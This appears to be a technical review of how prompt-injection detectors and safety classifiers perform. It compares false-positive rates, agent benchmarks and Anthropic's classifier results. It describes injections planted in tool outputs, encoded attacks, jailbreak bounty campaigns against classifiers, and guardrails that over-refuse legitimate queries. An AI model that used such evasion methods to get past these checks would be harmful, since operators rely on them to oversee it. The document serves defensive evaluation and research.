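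The DeBERTa figures in this second analysis are hard to reconcile. The paper gives 15.5% as the lowest false-positive rate on the whole hard-benign set with a recall of at least 50%, but the same passage also reports that DeBERTa can just meet the 10% limit with a recall of 92.2%. Given how few ordinary messages it flags, that recall would mean an F1 of about 0.96, which meets both targets on the whole set. The figures may come from different training runs or from a finer set of thresholds. The spacing of thresholds matters because the useful ones can be extremely close to 1. Jacob and colleagues, for example, needed 0.99988 for PromptGuard. None of the tested thresholds solved the problem, but the sweep doesn't quite rule out a setting between the highest ones.

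#### Recalibration keeps the order of the scores

Another possible explanation is that the detectors are simply overconfident. A detector is well calibrated if about 90% of the messages it scores at 0.9 are attacks. Shire and Kim used temperature scaling, which converts a score s to its log-odds, divides by a constant T and converts the result back:

new score = σ(log(s / (1 − s)) / T), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

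For DeBERTa, the best T was 2.02. A score of 0.98 has log-odds of 3.89, and dividing by T gives 1.93, which is a score of 0.87. A score of 0.02 becomes 0.13. Dividing by T roughly halved the average gap between the scores and the actual share of attacks, from 0.0114 to 0.0052.

At a threshold of 0.5, though, the false-positive rate on the whole hard-benign set stayed at 38.25%, because dividing by a positive number can't move a score across 0.5. At any other threshold, the operator could get the same verdicts from the original scores by choosing the matching threshold. The same is true of any recalibration that preserves the order of the scores. To pass a legitimate prompt that scores higher than most attacks while still blocking those attacks, the detector has to rank them differently, which normally means changing the detector.

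### Retraining fixed the authored prompts

Shire and Kim next added 419 hard benign prompts to the training data and retrained DeBERTa and DistilBERT. The added prompts didn't overlap with the test prompts, but they resembled the authored test prompts in style.

| | DeBERTa before | DeBERTa after | DistilBERT before | DistilBERT after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, test split | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.983 | 0.983 |
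| FPR, authored | 48.1% | 0.1% | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| FPR, public corpora | 31.4% | 31.0% | 46.1% | 39.0% |
| FPR, whole hard-benign set | 38.3% | 18.4% | 47.0% | 23.6% |

The false-positive rate on the whole set seems to have halved, but nearly all of DeBERTa's improvement came from the authored prompts. Testing only on those prompts would have suggested that 419 examples had solved the problem. DistilBERT improved by seven points on the public-corpus prompts, but the change varied so much across the five training runs that it could be chance. F1 on the test split did not show any of these differences.

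The number of added prompts doesn't seem to limit the improvement on the public-corpus prompts, since pools of 100, 200, 300 and 419 gave similar rates. A change of threshold doesn't explain the improvement on the authored prompts, because the false-positive rate on the whole hard-benign set barely changed when Shire and Kim applied the retrained detectors' thresholds to the original detectors.

The detectors may have learned to recognise the style of the authored prompts instead of learning to distinguish harmless discussion of attacks from real ones. The obvious next experiment, which Shire and Kim haven't tried, is to add prompts from public corpora to the training data. It would need separate corpora for training and testing, because otherwise the detectors could rely on the style of the new corpus.

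### Separating wording from source

The public-corpus prompts might be hard because of how users phrase them, or because of something else about their source. To separate the two, Shire and Kim flagged every prompt that contained an explicit instruction to take on a persona ("act as a..."), imagine a situation, or run a command. They left out patterns that had matched harmless text in an earlier check.

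DeBERTa flagged 59.1% of the marked prompts and 24.7% of the rest. The difference also appeared within a single source. Among LMSYS prompts that didn't discuss AI, DeBERTa flagged 62.7% of those with an explicit instruction and 38.3% of the others.

The false positive rate also varied by source. DeBERTa flagged 37.0% of the prompts from LMSYS, 18.3% of those from OpenAssistant and 4.7% of those from Dolly. Shire and Kim calculated partial correlations, which measure how strongly two things vary together when a third is held constant. Both wording and source correlated modestly with false positives, wording at 0.248 with source held constant and source at 0.169 with wording held constant.

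This doesn't show which feature of the source matters. The marks cover only three kinds of phrase, so any other difference in wording counts as an effect of source. The detectors' training data also included paraphrases of OpenAssistant and Dolly messages but nothing from LMSYS, which could explain why the LMSYS rate is the highest. The LMSYS prompts are unedited apart from the removal of personal details, while GPT-4o-mini reworded the ordinary legitimate messages, so the two groups differ in both topic and style. Unedited LMSYS prompts about cooking or travel would separate these effects, but the benchmark has none.

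Holding out a whole source, as Fomin did, is a more direct test. One of his datasets consists entirely of legitimate emails from the energy company Enron. The detector flagged 0.8% of the test emails when its training data included other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it included none. The two tests used different samples of emails, so the comparison isn't exact. Across the six datasets for which he could make this comparison, the loss of accuracy ranged from 1 to 25 points.

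Results from one base model may not hold for another. A detector built on Llama 3.1 8B caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a held-out dataset, while one built on the smaller Qwen 3.5 2B caught none. Fomin also tried seven standard methods for making a classifier less dependent on its training sources, such as reweighting the data. The best raised accuracy on held-out datasets by 0.7 points.

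These experiments compare three ways of splitting the data. A random split can put near copies of a message in both the training and test sets. A split by seed family prevents this, and a split by dataset also prevents the two sets from sharing a collection's style. The F1 of 0.988 comes from the split by seed family, so it applies to new messages from sources represented in the training data.

### Precision at 999 to 1

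Shire and Kim also calculated what precision would be if attacks were rarer, using recall and the false-positive rate at the thresholds with the best validation F1. They did not measure these figures on live traffic.

| Legitimate messages to attacks | DeBERTa | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| 90 to 10 | 0.893 | 0.813 |
| 99 to 1 | 0.431 | 0.284 |
| 999 to 1 | 0.070 | 0.038 |

At 999 to 1, roughly 13 of every 14 DeBERTa flags would be wrong. This estimate is optimistic for many services because it uses the false-positive rate on ordinary, paraphrased messages, which is about 1.3%. If 5% of legitimate messages resembled the public-corpus prompts, the overall false-positive rate would be nearly 3% and precision would fall to about 0.03.

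### NotInject and XSTest

Evaluators without their own logs often use published sets of hard benign prompts. NotInject, on which Li and Liu tested PromptGuard, contains 339 legitimate prompts, each with one, two or three words that are common in attacks. XSTest similarly tests whether safe prompts that resemble harmful requests are refused. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes how it pairs safe prompts containing alarming words, such as a question about killing a computer process, with unsafe counterparts. The set has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, and *Safety for Whom?* (2026) correctly uses only the safe ones to calculate over-refusal.

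Most recent guardrails do well on NotInject. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) tested eight, including their own LLaDA-Guard. Granite Guardian's false-positive rate rose from 1.8% with one trigger word to 10.6% with three, and Qwen3Guard's rose from zero to 3.5%. LLaDA-Guard and Google's ShieldGemma flagged nothing. But most of these guardrails are designed to detect harmful content, so words such as "ignore" are unlikely to trigger them. ShieldGemma may also have passed because it rarely flags anything. Two of its three versions had an average F1 of only about 0.35 on the researchers' sets of safe and unsafe messages.

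NotInject is also small, with only 339 prompts. In *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), adding one component to a rule-based detector increased its false positives from 3 to 13, or from 0.9% to 3.8%. Even a detector that flags none of the 339 prompts could still wrongly flag about 0.9% of similar prompts.

Small differences on XSTest need the same caution. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) introduced ARBITER, which writes out arguments that a prompt is safe and that it is unsafe before deciding. ARBITER flagged 4.8% of the 250 safe prompts. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* introduced a faster successor, LR-Guard, and presents its rate of 4.0% as an improvement. The difference is two prompts, and LR-Guard missed three more of the 200 unsafe prompts than ARBITER did.

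That version of LR-Guard flagged 40% of the safe prompts in AEGIS 2.0, another public collection. Different labelling rules could explain part of this, since a version trained on AEGIS 2.0 flagged only 16% of those prompts. Nobody could have predicted the 40% from XSTest, where the guardrail handled questions such as "How can I not bomb the test at school?" well.

WildGuard's results are just as uneven. In the comparison by Lek and colleagues, it had the highest F1 on XSTest and flagged only 1% to 3% of NotInject. But it flagged 23% of the harmless prompts in PHTest, a machine-generated set with questions such as how to kill a mosquito. XSTest and PHTest both test how guardrails handle alarming words in harmless requests, so a guardrail's results can differ even between two sets with the same purpose.

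Results on ordinary messages don't predict results on these sets either. *PGuard* (2026), a report on an Alibaba guardrail, gives average block rates of 3.7% to 5.1% on harmless queries from Alpaca and WildChat, and 6.1% to 15.4% on XSTest and a similar set, OR-Bench. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) found a wider gap with two defences that add safety instructions to a model's prompt. With either defence, the model refused fewer than 1% of ordinary reasoning, maths and coding tasks. On XSTest, its refusal rate was 12% without the defences, and they raised it by 8 and 16 percentage points.

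A system that blocks too little can also get a perfect score on the safe prompts. The model in *IndicGuard* (2026) refused none of XSTest's safe prompts but complied with 41% of the unsafe ones. F1 on the full set is a poor substitute, because a system that flagged every prompt would score 0.62.

A more basic limitation of authored sets is that their writers have to guess what will confuse a guardrail. NotInject and XSTest mostly test suspicious words, but real users also paste in documents, assign personas and write long instructions, and PIDS-Bench suggests that this kind of structure matters a lot. Developers can also train on prompts in the style of an authored set, as DeBERTa's drop from 48.1% to 0.1% showed. Authored sets help identify which words or phrases cause mistakes, but estimating how many legitimate users a guardrail will block requires messages from those users.

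### Languages, conversations and adaptive attackers

PIDS-Bench contains only standalone messages in English. A detector's false-positive rate could be quite different in another language. Because each message stands alone, the benchmark doesn't include attacks spread over several turns. It also lacks context that might show a suspicious-looking question to be harmless, such as an earlier message about a security course.

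The benchmark tests only small detectors, the largest with about a billion parameters. Larger guardrails that reason about a message might be better at telling a discussion of an attack from an actual attack, but Shire and Kim's results don't show whether they are.

The attackers are also static, so they can't see whether the detector blocked a message, reword it and try again. The benchmark does include 405 attacks disguised with digits for letters, lookalike characters or invisible characters. DeBERTa caught 98.7% of them, but its training data contained the same tricks. Shire and Kim consider recall on encoded attacks and tool injections an upper bound, because one model wrote the paraphrases for both training and testing. The same caution applies to recall on the whole test split if attackers can adapt, because they can try many times and need only one attempt to get through. People with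 legitimate questions about security may give up after the first refusal.

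## Fifteen injection detectors: do benchmark results carry over to agents?

An AI agent reads tool outputs as well as its user's messages. These outputs, such as emails, calendar entries, web pages and bank records, often contain text written by other people, which could include a prompt injection. One common defence is to run a small injection detector on every tool output before the agent reads it. If the detector flags an output, the system drops it or stops the task.

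Teams often choose a detector by its benchmark scores. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Zhuowen Liu, Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, October 2026) tests whether those scores predict how a detector behaves inside an agent. Liu ran fifteen detectors and two general-purpose language models prompted to act as judges on three benchmarks. The detector with the best recall on one benchmark missed 98% of the injections in another.

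### Replaying the correct tool calls

Two of the benchmarks test agents. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank, and gives an agent 97 tasks such as paying a bill. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Both include the correct tool calls for each task. The third benchmark, BIPIA, has no agent and consists of emails, tables and answers to coding questions, with and without planted instructions.

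Liu collected tool outputs from both agent benchmarks without running a language model. A program made the recorded calls in order and saved what the tools returned, which gave 339 outputs from AgentDojo and 1,533 from τ-bench. Nobody had planted attacks in the simulated data, so every output is benign by construction and needs no human label. In logs from a live service, an unnoticed attack can end up among the benign examples.

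Replay requires tools that always return the same output for the same call. τ-bench's tools do, because they are Python functions working on a fixed database, but a live web search would not. Replay also follows the ideal path through each task. A real agent makes wrong calls, repeats itself and gets error messages, and the detector has to screen those outputs too.

To get outputs with injections, Liu put attack texts from existing benchmarks into the places where an outsider could write, then made the same calls again. Liu labelled an output as injected if it differed from its clean version and benign if it was identical. Liu had first searched each output for the attack text, but AgentDojo reformats long text before returning it, so the search missed every output with one type of attack and labelled them all benign. A detector that caught those attacks would have seemed to raise false alarms.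 As in OpenSOC-AI, an overly strict text match produced wrong results without any error message.

τ-bench has no built-in places for attacks, so Liu put them in product names, which a seller on a marketplace could write. Product reviews or messages from sellers might have favoured different detectors.

### Recall on three benchmarks

The table gives recall at a 1% false-positive rate for seven of the detectors and one of the judges.

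| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B as a judge | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

PIGuard (formerly InjecGuard) came first on BIPIA and thirteenth of fifteen on AgentDojo. According to Liu, a 2025 comparison by Mozilla.ai had used BIPIA's emails and tables to conclude that PIGuard was effective against injections of this kind.

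Liu compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, a correlation measure that has nothing to do with τ-bench. It takes every pair of detectors and checks whether both benchmarks put the two in the same order:

Kendall's τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

A τ of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means that as many pairs of detectors disagree in order as agree. Fifteen detectors form 105 pairs. τ was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, or about 53 pairs in the same order and 52 in opposite orders. It was 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks and 0.31 between BIPIA and τ-bench. With so few detectors, neither 0.28 nor 0.31 is clearly different from zero, but a moderate correlation is also possible.

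Part of the disagreement comes from what each benchmark counts as an injection. All of AgentDojo's attacks try to make the agent do something consequential, such as sending money. BIPIA also includes instructions that only change how the agent answers or ask for an unrelated, harmless task. PIGuard caught 93% of the unrelated tasks, while no other detector or judge caught more than 39%. An operator who doesn't mind harmless distractions could reasonably ignore that part of BIPIA.

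Detectors for web agents also perform very differently from one benchmark to another. In *WARD*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that one such detector, BrowseSafe, caught 94.8% of the attacks in one benchmark and none in two others. BrowseSafe processes only the text of a page, so it can't detect an attack that appears only in an image, which may explain some of the gap.

#### How firm are the AgentDojo figures?

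Liu's thresholds favour the detectors because they were set on the same benign outputs used for scoring. The 585 benign outputs in the main AgentDojo test are also only 195 distinct outputs, each counted once for each of three attack types, since benign outputs are by definition unchanged by the attack. A 1% limit on 195 outputs allows only one false positive, or two with rounding, and a single unusual output can change the threshold substantially. The Llama judge's recall of 55.3% has a 95% interval from 26.6% to 75.2% because a few benign outputs had high scores.

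Those 195 outputs also seem to be easier than average. At its default threshold, PIGuard flagged 20.0% of them but 29.5% of all 339 clean outputs, so it must have flagged about 42% of the other 144, which are the clean versions of the outputs that an attacker could alter. A threshold that flags 1% of the 195 could therefore flag considerably more of an agent's ordinary tool outputs. PIGuard would still perform poorly at a stricter threshold, which would lower its 2.1% recall further.

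The judges' results also depend on their prompts. Liu used one prompt, which gave the judge the user's request and asked whether the tool output tried to make the assistant do anything else. Fomin tried four prompts with the same Llama model. Its recall on injections hidden in third-party text ranged from 11%, with a false-positive rate of 1.4%, to 93%, with a false-positive rate of 18.9%. The prompt with the highest recall also flagged 91% of BIPIA's harmless emails. A judge's score therefore applies only to one model with one prompt, and Liu's judges might have scored closer to the best detectors with a better prompt.

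### From flagged outputs to blocked tasks

In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to change a password and pay a bill. The password tool returns a short message confirming the change. PIGuard scores this message 1.00, so a system that stops when the detector flags something would never pay the bill.

Liu counts a task as blocked if the detector flags at least one of the task's benign outputs. The next table uses each detector's default threshold, so its figures can't be combined with the recall figures above. For example, PIGuard's recall on AgentDojo is 73.1% at the default threshold rather than 2.1%.

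| Detector | AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks blocked | τ-bench outputs flagged | τ-bench tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 46.2% | 67.7% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 4.4% | 6.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% | 20.9% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 80.3% |
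| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9% | 53.6% | 4.8% | 9.3% |

PIGuard flagged 100 of the 339 outputs, and these were spread over 58 of the 97 tasks. An AgentDojo task has 3.5 outputs on average, and each one is another chance to be blocked. If false positives struck at random with a rate f, the share of tasks with k outputs that the detector blocked would be

1 − (1 − f)^k

With f = 0.295, the formula gives a 65% chance of blocking a task with three outputs and a 75% chance for a task with four. The measured rate of 59.8% is lower, partly because some tasks have several flagged outputs and a task can be blocked only once. The chance rises with the number of outputs. Even at a false-positive rate of 1%, it is 18% for a task with 20 outputs.

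The detectors can also rank differently depending on whether we count flagged outputs or blocked tasks. Prompt Guard 1 flagged more AgentDojo outputs than PIGuard, 108 against 100, but blocked six fewer tasks. Users notice whether the agent finished the job, so the share of blocked tasks is more useful to them.

False-positive rankings carried over between the two agent benchmarks much better than recall rankings. Kendall's τ for false positives was 0.67, so about five in six pairs of detectors were in the same order on both benchmarks. False-positive rates could still change a lot. Prismor's rose from 6.5% to 46.2%, while Prompt Guard 1's fell from 31.9% to 4.8%. Rates on ordinary text were poor predictors of rates on agent tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30.1% of AgentDojo's tool outputs and 66.9% of τ-bench's.

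#### Checks with live agents

A replay can only estimate how many tasks a working agent would fail because of a detector. In *SpanGuard*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran live agents on AgentDojo without attacks. An agent using gpt-4.1-mini solved 73.7% of its tasks with no detector and 40.0% with PIGuard. If PIGuard had blocked 59.8% of tasks regardless of whether the agent could solve them, the success rate would have dropped to about 30%. The replay estimate was therefore on the right scale but somewhat overstated the loss, perhaps because an agent can sometimes finish a task without the flagged output.

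In the same test, the agent's task success rate with Prompt Guard was 75.8%, no lower than without it. But Prompt Guard didn't protect the agent very well. Two of the six types of attack never succeeded with it running, while the other four succeeded nearly as often as without it.

Debenedetti and colleagues had already seen the problem in 2024. They ran a ProtectAI detector that stopped the agent whenever it flagged anything, and reported that it had too many false positives and significantly reduced how many tasks the agent completed.

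For web agents, the share of tasks lost to false positives can be smaller than the false-positive rate. Cao and colleagues found that the larger version of a guard called WebAgentGuard flagged 13.1% of harmless steps, but the agent lost about 8 tasks in every 100. A flag doesn't change the outcome of a task the agent would have failed anyway. With the smaller version, the guard flagged 7.8% of steps on a Reddit-like site and the agent lost 13.2% of tasks, whereas on a GitLab site it flagged 9.2% of steps and the agent lost 6.4%. An evaluator has to measure both flagged steps and lost tasks, because the ratio between them varies.

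The loss also depends on what the system does after a flag. *WebAgentGuard* (2026) describes a version that asks the user once about a flagged page and then continues, which recovers part of the loss. The experiment assumes the user correctly confirms harmless pages, and it doesn't measure how often a busy user would approve harmful ones.

### What the detectors saw in training

PIGuard's developers published its training data, so Liu could check it for overlap with the benchmarks. After standardizing spacing and capitalization, Liu searched the data for the first 80 characters of every BIPIA attack and the first 120 characters of every clean BIPIA document. This search finds only exact copies, so the true overlap could be larger.

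BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half. PIGuard's training data contained 65 of the 75 text attacks and 6 of the 50 code attacks in the training half, but none of the attacks in the test half. It also contained 31% of BIPIA's clean emails. Of PIGuard's training examples, 1,116 were complete BIPIA inputs, including the email, table or code answer.

Li and Liu (Xiaogeng Liu, not the author of the audit) built PIGuard's training set from 20 open datasets, with 61,089 benign examples and 15,666 injections. Training on one half of a benchmark and testing on the other is standard practice, but the result measures performance on familiar material, because the two halves come from the same generator and their attacks sit in the same kinds of document. Removing the attacks PIGuard had seen lowered its recall only from 97.9% to 95.1%. The clean emails may matter as well, because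 a detector that has learned that certain emails are harmless will have fewer false positives on them, which permits a lower threshold.

#### The same attacks in a different form

PIGuard's training data also contained 53 of the 62 attack texts that Liu planted in τ-bench's product names, but only as short prompts. Among tool outputs of the same kind, PIGuard caught 52.1% of those containing one of these 53 attacks and 55.8% of those containing one of the other nine.

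Having seen the attack text before therefore gave no visible advantage when the surrounding text was new. Judging from the published rates, only about 100 outputs contained unfamiliar attacks, drawn from nine attack texts, so although the comparison rules out a large benefit from memorised attacks, it could have missed a difference of ten points in either direction.

Horizon-Labs, by contrast, had the highest recall on both agent benchmarks without any sign of having trained on their attacks. Its developers published the program that assembles its training data, and Liu searched the five sources containing injections in documents or tool outputs. None of the three benchmarks' attack texts appeared in them. Liu concludes that a detector works on inputs whose form resembles its training inputs, and that this similarity matters more than having seen the same attacks.

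The evidence for this is only suggestive, because Horizon-Labs and PIGuard differ in more than their training data. Horizon-Labs is also newer and reads up to 2,048 tokens at a time, compared with PIGuard's 512. Sheltron was also trained on agent inputs, yet it caught only 20.1% of AgentDojo's injections, while Prompt Guard 2, which has no documented training of this kind, caught 69.4%. A direct test would train one base model twice on the same attacks, once as short prompts and once inside tool outputs, with everything else unchanged.

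Two other results support the idea that form matters. Tool outputs in AgentDojo use YAML, a format that puts a label before each value. When Liu removed the labels, PIGuard's false-positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, while its recall at the default threshold stayed about the same. PIGuard's training data may explain this. Li and Liu added 435 generated examples in formats such as JSON, tables and log files, and describe them as injections, with no matching set of harmless examples. PIGuard could have learned to flag structured text, although nobody has tested this. Removing the labels didn't solve the main problem, because recall at a 1% false-positive rate rose only to 3.0%.

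*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) tracks one detector, Prompt Guard 2, as it is trained on new examples. During training, the share of harmless Wikipedia passages it flagged rose from 0% to 47%. Its recall on attacks hidden in Wikipedia text also rose, so it had probably learned in part to flag that kind of text. On every other source, the false-positive rate stayed at 3% or below. F1 on the whole test set improved from 0.934 after the first pass through the training data to 0.941 after the third. A developer choosing by F1 would therefore have picked the version that flags nearly half of the harmless Wikipedia passages.

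### Public prompts and new prompts

Few developers publish their training data, so evaluators often write new prompts and compare the results with those on public ones. Young did this for ten guardrails in November 2025, using 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B did best on the public prompts, with 91.0% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones.

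Young suggests that guardrails may have been trained on the public prompts or fitted too closely to their style, but acknowledges that the results can't prove this. A simpler explanation is that benign prompts make up about 38% of the public set (500 of 1,300) but only 7% of the new one (10 of 145). A guardrail that lets almost everything through would lose accuracy on the new set even if its recall stayed the same.

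Young's other figures can be used to separate the two effects. The recall estimates below assume that each guardrail handled benign prompts equally well in both sets. The new set has only ten benign prompts, so if that assumption is wrong, the estimates would shift by a few points at most.

| Guardrail | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Estimated recall, public | Estimated recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
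| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard, 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84% | 38% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2, 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 49% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |

The mixture explains nearly all of Llama Guard's 26-point drop, since its recall was low on both sets, but almost none of the drop for Qwen3Guard, whose recall fell by about 60 points. Young recommends Granite Guardian for its small drop, but that model missed about half of the attacks in both sets.

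For Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, several explanations remain. They may have been trained on the public prompts. The new attacks may be harder, because Young wrote them to sound like plausible professional requests, and most don't state a harmful aim. The labels may also follow a policy that the guardrails were never meant to apply. In one of the new attacks, a customer asks for a late refund because their grandmother has died. A shop might want its assistant to refuse, but a guardrail for harmful content isn't meant to block such a message. Young's annotators agreed closely on the labels (kappa 0.89), which shows that they shared a policy but not that the guardrails' developers did.

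Detectors can score lower on prompts from unfamiliar sources even when no test prompt has leaked into the training data. When Fomin held out whole datasets, ROC-AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points across four base models. A lower score on new prompts is therefore not enough to show contamination.

Each explanation predicts something different, so further tests could separate them:

- If guardrails have memorised the public prompts, recall should also fall on fresh prompts that make the same kinds of request just as openly. Where the training data is public, a search like Liu's would show whether the prompts were in it.
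- If the new attacks are harder, a guardrail that predates both sets should do worse on them too. It would need reasonable recall on the public attacks, because a guardrail that misses most of those has little room to fall.
- If the labels are the problem, recall should recover once people relabel the new prompts under each guardrail's own written policy, without seeing its verdicts.

Reporting recall and false positives separately would show the effect of the mixture without a new experiment. The other tests need more than 145 prompts, especially more benign ones. With ten benign prompts, a single mistake changes the false-positive rate by ten percentage points.

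## Anthropic's classifiers: measuring blocks on live traffic

Young had only ten new benign prompts. A company with a popular service handles millions of messages, nearly all of them legitimate, and can count how many its guardrail blocks, as Anthropic did for its Constitutional Classifiers. This count puts an upper limit on the false-positive rate, but it doesn't reveal missed attacks, and the rate can change with the next model update.

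### Three versions in 2025

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained one classifier to check what users send to Claude and another to check Claude's answers as it writes them. A language model generated training data from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. The forbidden subjects concern weapons of mass destruction.

| Version | Forbidden subject | Test of detection | Effect on Claude.ai traffic |
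|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | About 4,720 hours of attacks by people | About 44% refused |
| Improved | The same | A tenth of the prompts from those attacks | About 1.74% refused |
| Improved, narrower | Chemical weapons | 5,681 synthetic attacks | Refusals up by 0.38 percentage points |

Of the 405 people invited to attack the prototype, about 183 actively took part. None found a single method that got detailed answers to all ten target questions. But the prototype refused 44% of traffic, too much for any company to deploy. The version with the 0.38-point increase in refusals was tested only against automated attacks, so the paper's two best-known results come from different systems.

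That third version stopped over 95% of the synthetic attacks, compared with 14% for Claude alone. The attacks used techniques that weren't in the training data, but they all targeted the same ten questions. The researchers also seem to have used these attacks to choose the thresholds, which would make the 95% figure slightly too high.

Anthropic measured how much the classifiers increased refusals on a random sample of 5,000 conversations from free and paying users. The refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. Anthropic describes the increase as not statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the true increase is zero. If the classifiers ran on the same conversations as the baseline, they could only add refusals, and 19 extra refusals suggest a true increase of between 0.2 and 0.6 points. The classifiers also raised the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

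The increase was larger for chemistry questions. Claude refused 3.6% of 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. They flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 26% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Exam questions are legitimate by design, so the MMLU and GPQA figures are false-positive rates.

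### Four systems in 2026

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares a new version of the two-classifier design with three successors. The first reads each answer together with the question. The second adds a less compute-intensive classifier that screens every exchange and passes on only the suspicious ones. The third, the production system, screens with a probe, a linear classifier that reads Claude's internal activations.

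The researchers offered rewards for jailbreaks that got substantial answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The table counts those as serious.

| System | Compute cost | Serious jailbreaks found | Live queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Question and answer together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
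| Two stages | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Production system, with probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The compute figures are relative to the first row. If that design still adds 23.7% to the compute needed to run Claude, the production system adds about 0.8%, consistent with Anthropic's figure of roughly 1%.

The production system refused 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.073% when Anthropic reran the older design. This is the closest available comparison, and it gives a reduction of about a third. Cunningham and colleagues instead compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, which would be a reduction of almost 90%, but the older figure measures the increase in refused conversations rather than the share of queries refused. The Claude models, forbidden subjects and thresholds also differ. Both intermediate systems refused fewer queries than the production system.

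The evidence on jailbreaks is also weaker than the number of attempts suggests. At the rate attackers succeeded against the first system, they would have found about 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average in 198,000 attempts, and they would have found one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The rewards and half of the questions also changed between campaigns. Nobody in the reward programme found a jailbreak that got the two-stage system to answer all eight questions, but experts outside the programme did.

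For a more controlled comparison, the researchers collected about 7,000 exchanges from attackers whose work was not in the training data. This split by attacker serves the same purpose as the split by seed family in PIDS-Bench. On this set, the probe used alone missed about 1.4% of attacks.

### Later figures from Fable 5

Anthropic released a more capable model, Claude Fable 5, in June 2026. Anthropic chose to block almost all biology queries at launch, expecting many false positives, because it considered misuse in biology potentially catastrophic. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers. By September, Anthropic listed biology among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates.

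Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*. This per-session rate can't be compared directly with a per-query rate of 0.05%. If each query had an independent 0.05% chance of being blocked, a session of 100 queries would have a 4.9% chance of at least one block.

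An average over sessions also hides large differences between users. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% with its safeguards active. If blocked questions caused the whole drop, the safeguards stopped about 40% of the questions the model would have answered correctly.

### What an unlabelled block rate can show

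An operator who counts blocks without labelling any messages knows only the block rate b, the share of all messages that the guardrail blocks. With attack share p, recall R and false-positive rate f,

b = pR + (1 − p)f

This is the denominator of the precision formula. The blocked legitimate messages, (1 − p)f, can't outnumber all the blocked messages, so

f ≤ b / (1 − p)

When attacks are rare, this limit is almost exactly b. At a block rate of 0.05%, the false-positive rate can't exceed 0.0505% even if 1% of messages are attacks. The true rate could be much lower, because some of the blocked messages may be attacks.

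The block rate alone gives no information about recall. Each row below describes a million messages with 500 blocks.

| Attacks | Attacks blocked | Legitimate messages blocked | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 400 | 100% | 0.040% |
| 100 | 0 | 500 | 0% | 0.050% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0 | 50% | 0% |

Anthropic's 0.05% is consistent with all three. United Nations University calls it a "false positive rate" in an article on the classifiers, but it is only an upper limit on that rate. Sharma and colleagues make the same mistake with the 1.74% in their paper. This makes a guardrail look worse for legitimate users than it is, and hides that nobody has checked which blocks were correct.

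*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, October 2026), a paper from the ride-hailing company Uber, extends this point to comparisons between two versions of a guardrail. The researchers record block rates and look for messages on which the current and proposed versions disagree. Neither the block rates nor the disagreements can be used to calculate an error rate until someone labels the messages, because the current version isn't always right.

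Suppose the proposed version blocks 400 messages that the current one allows. These could be attacks that the current version missed, ordinary customer requests, or a mix of both. If a reviewer labels a random 100 of them and finds 30 attacks, the proposed version blocks roughly 120 attacks and 280 legitimate messages that the current one allows.

Labelling only the disagreements would still miss the errors that both versions make. At Uber, a stronger model classifies production messages without access to the guardrail's verdict. Reviewers then check the cases where the model and the guardrail disagree, plus a sample of those where they agree. As with OpenAI's mixed samples, any estimate for all traffic has to weight the two groups by their share of that traffic.

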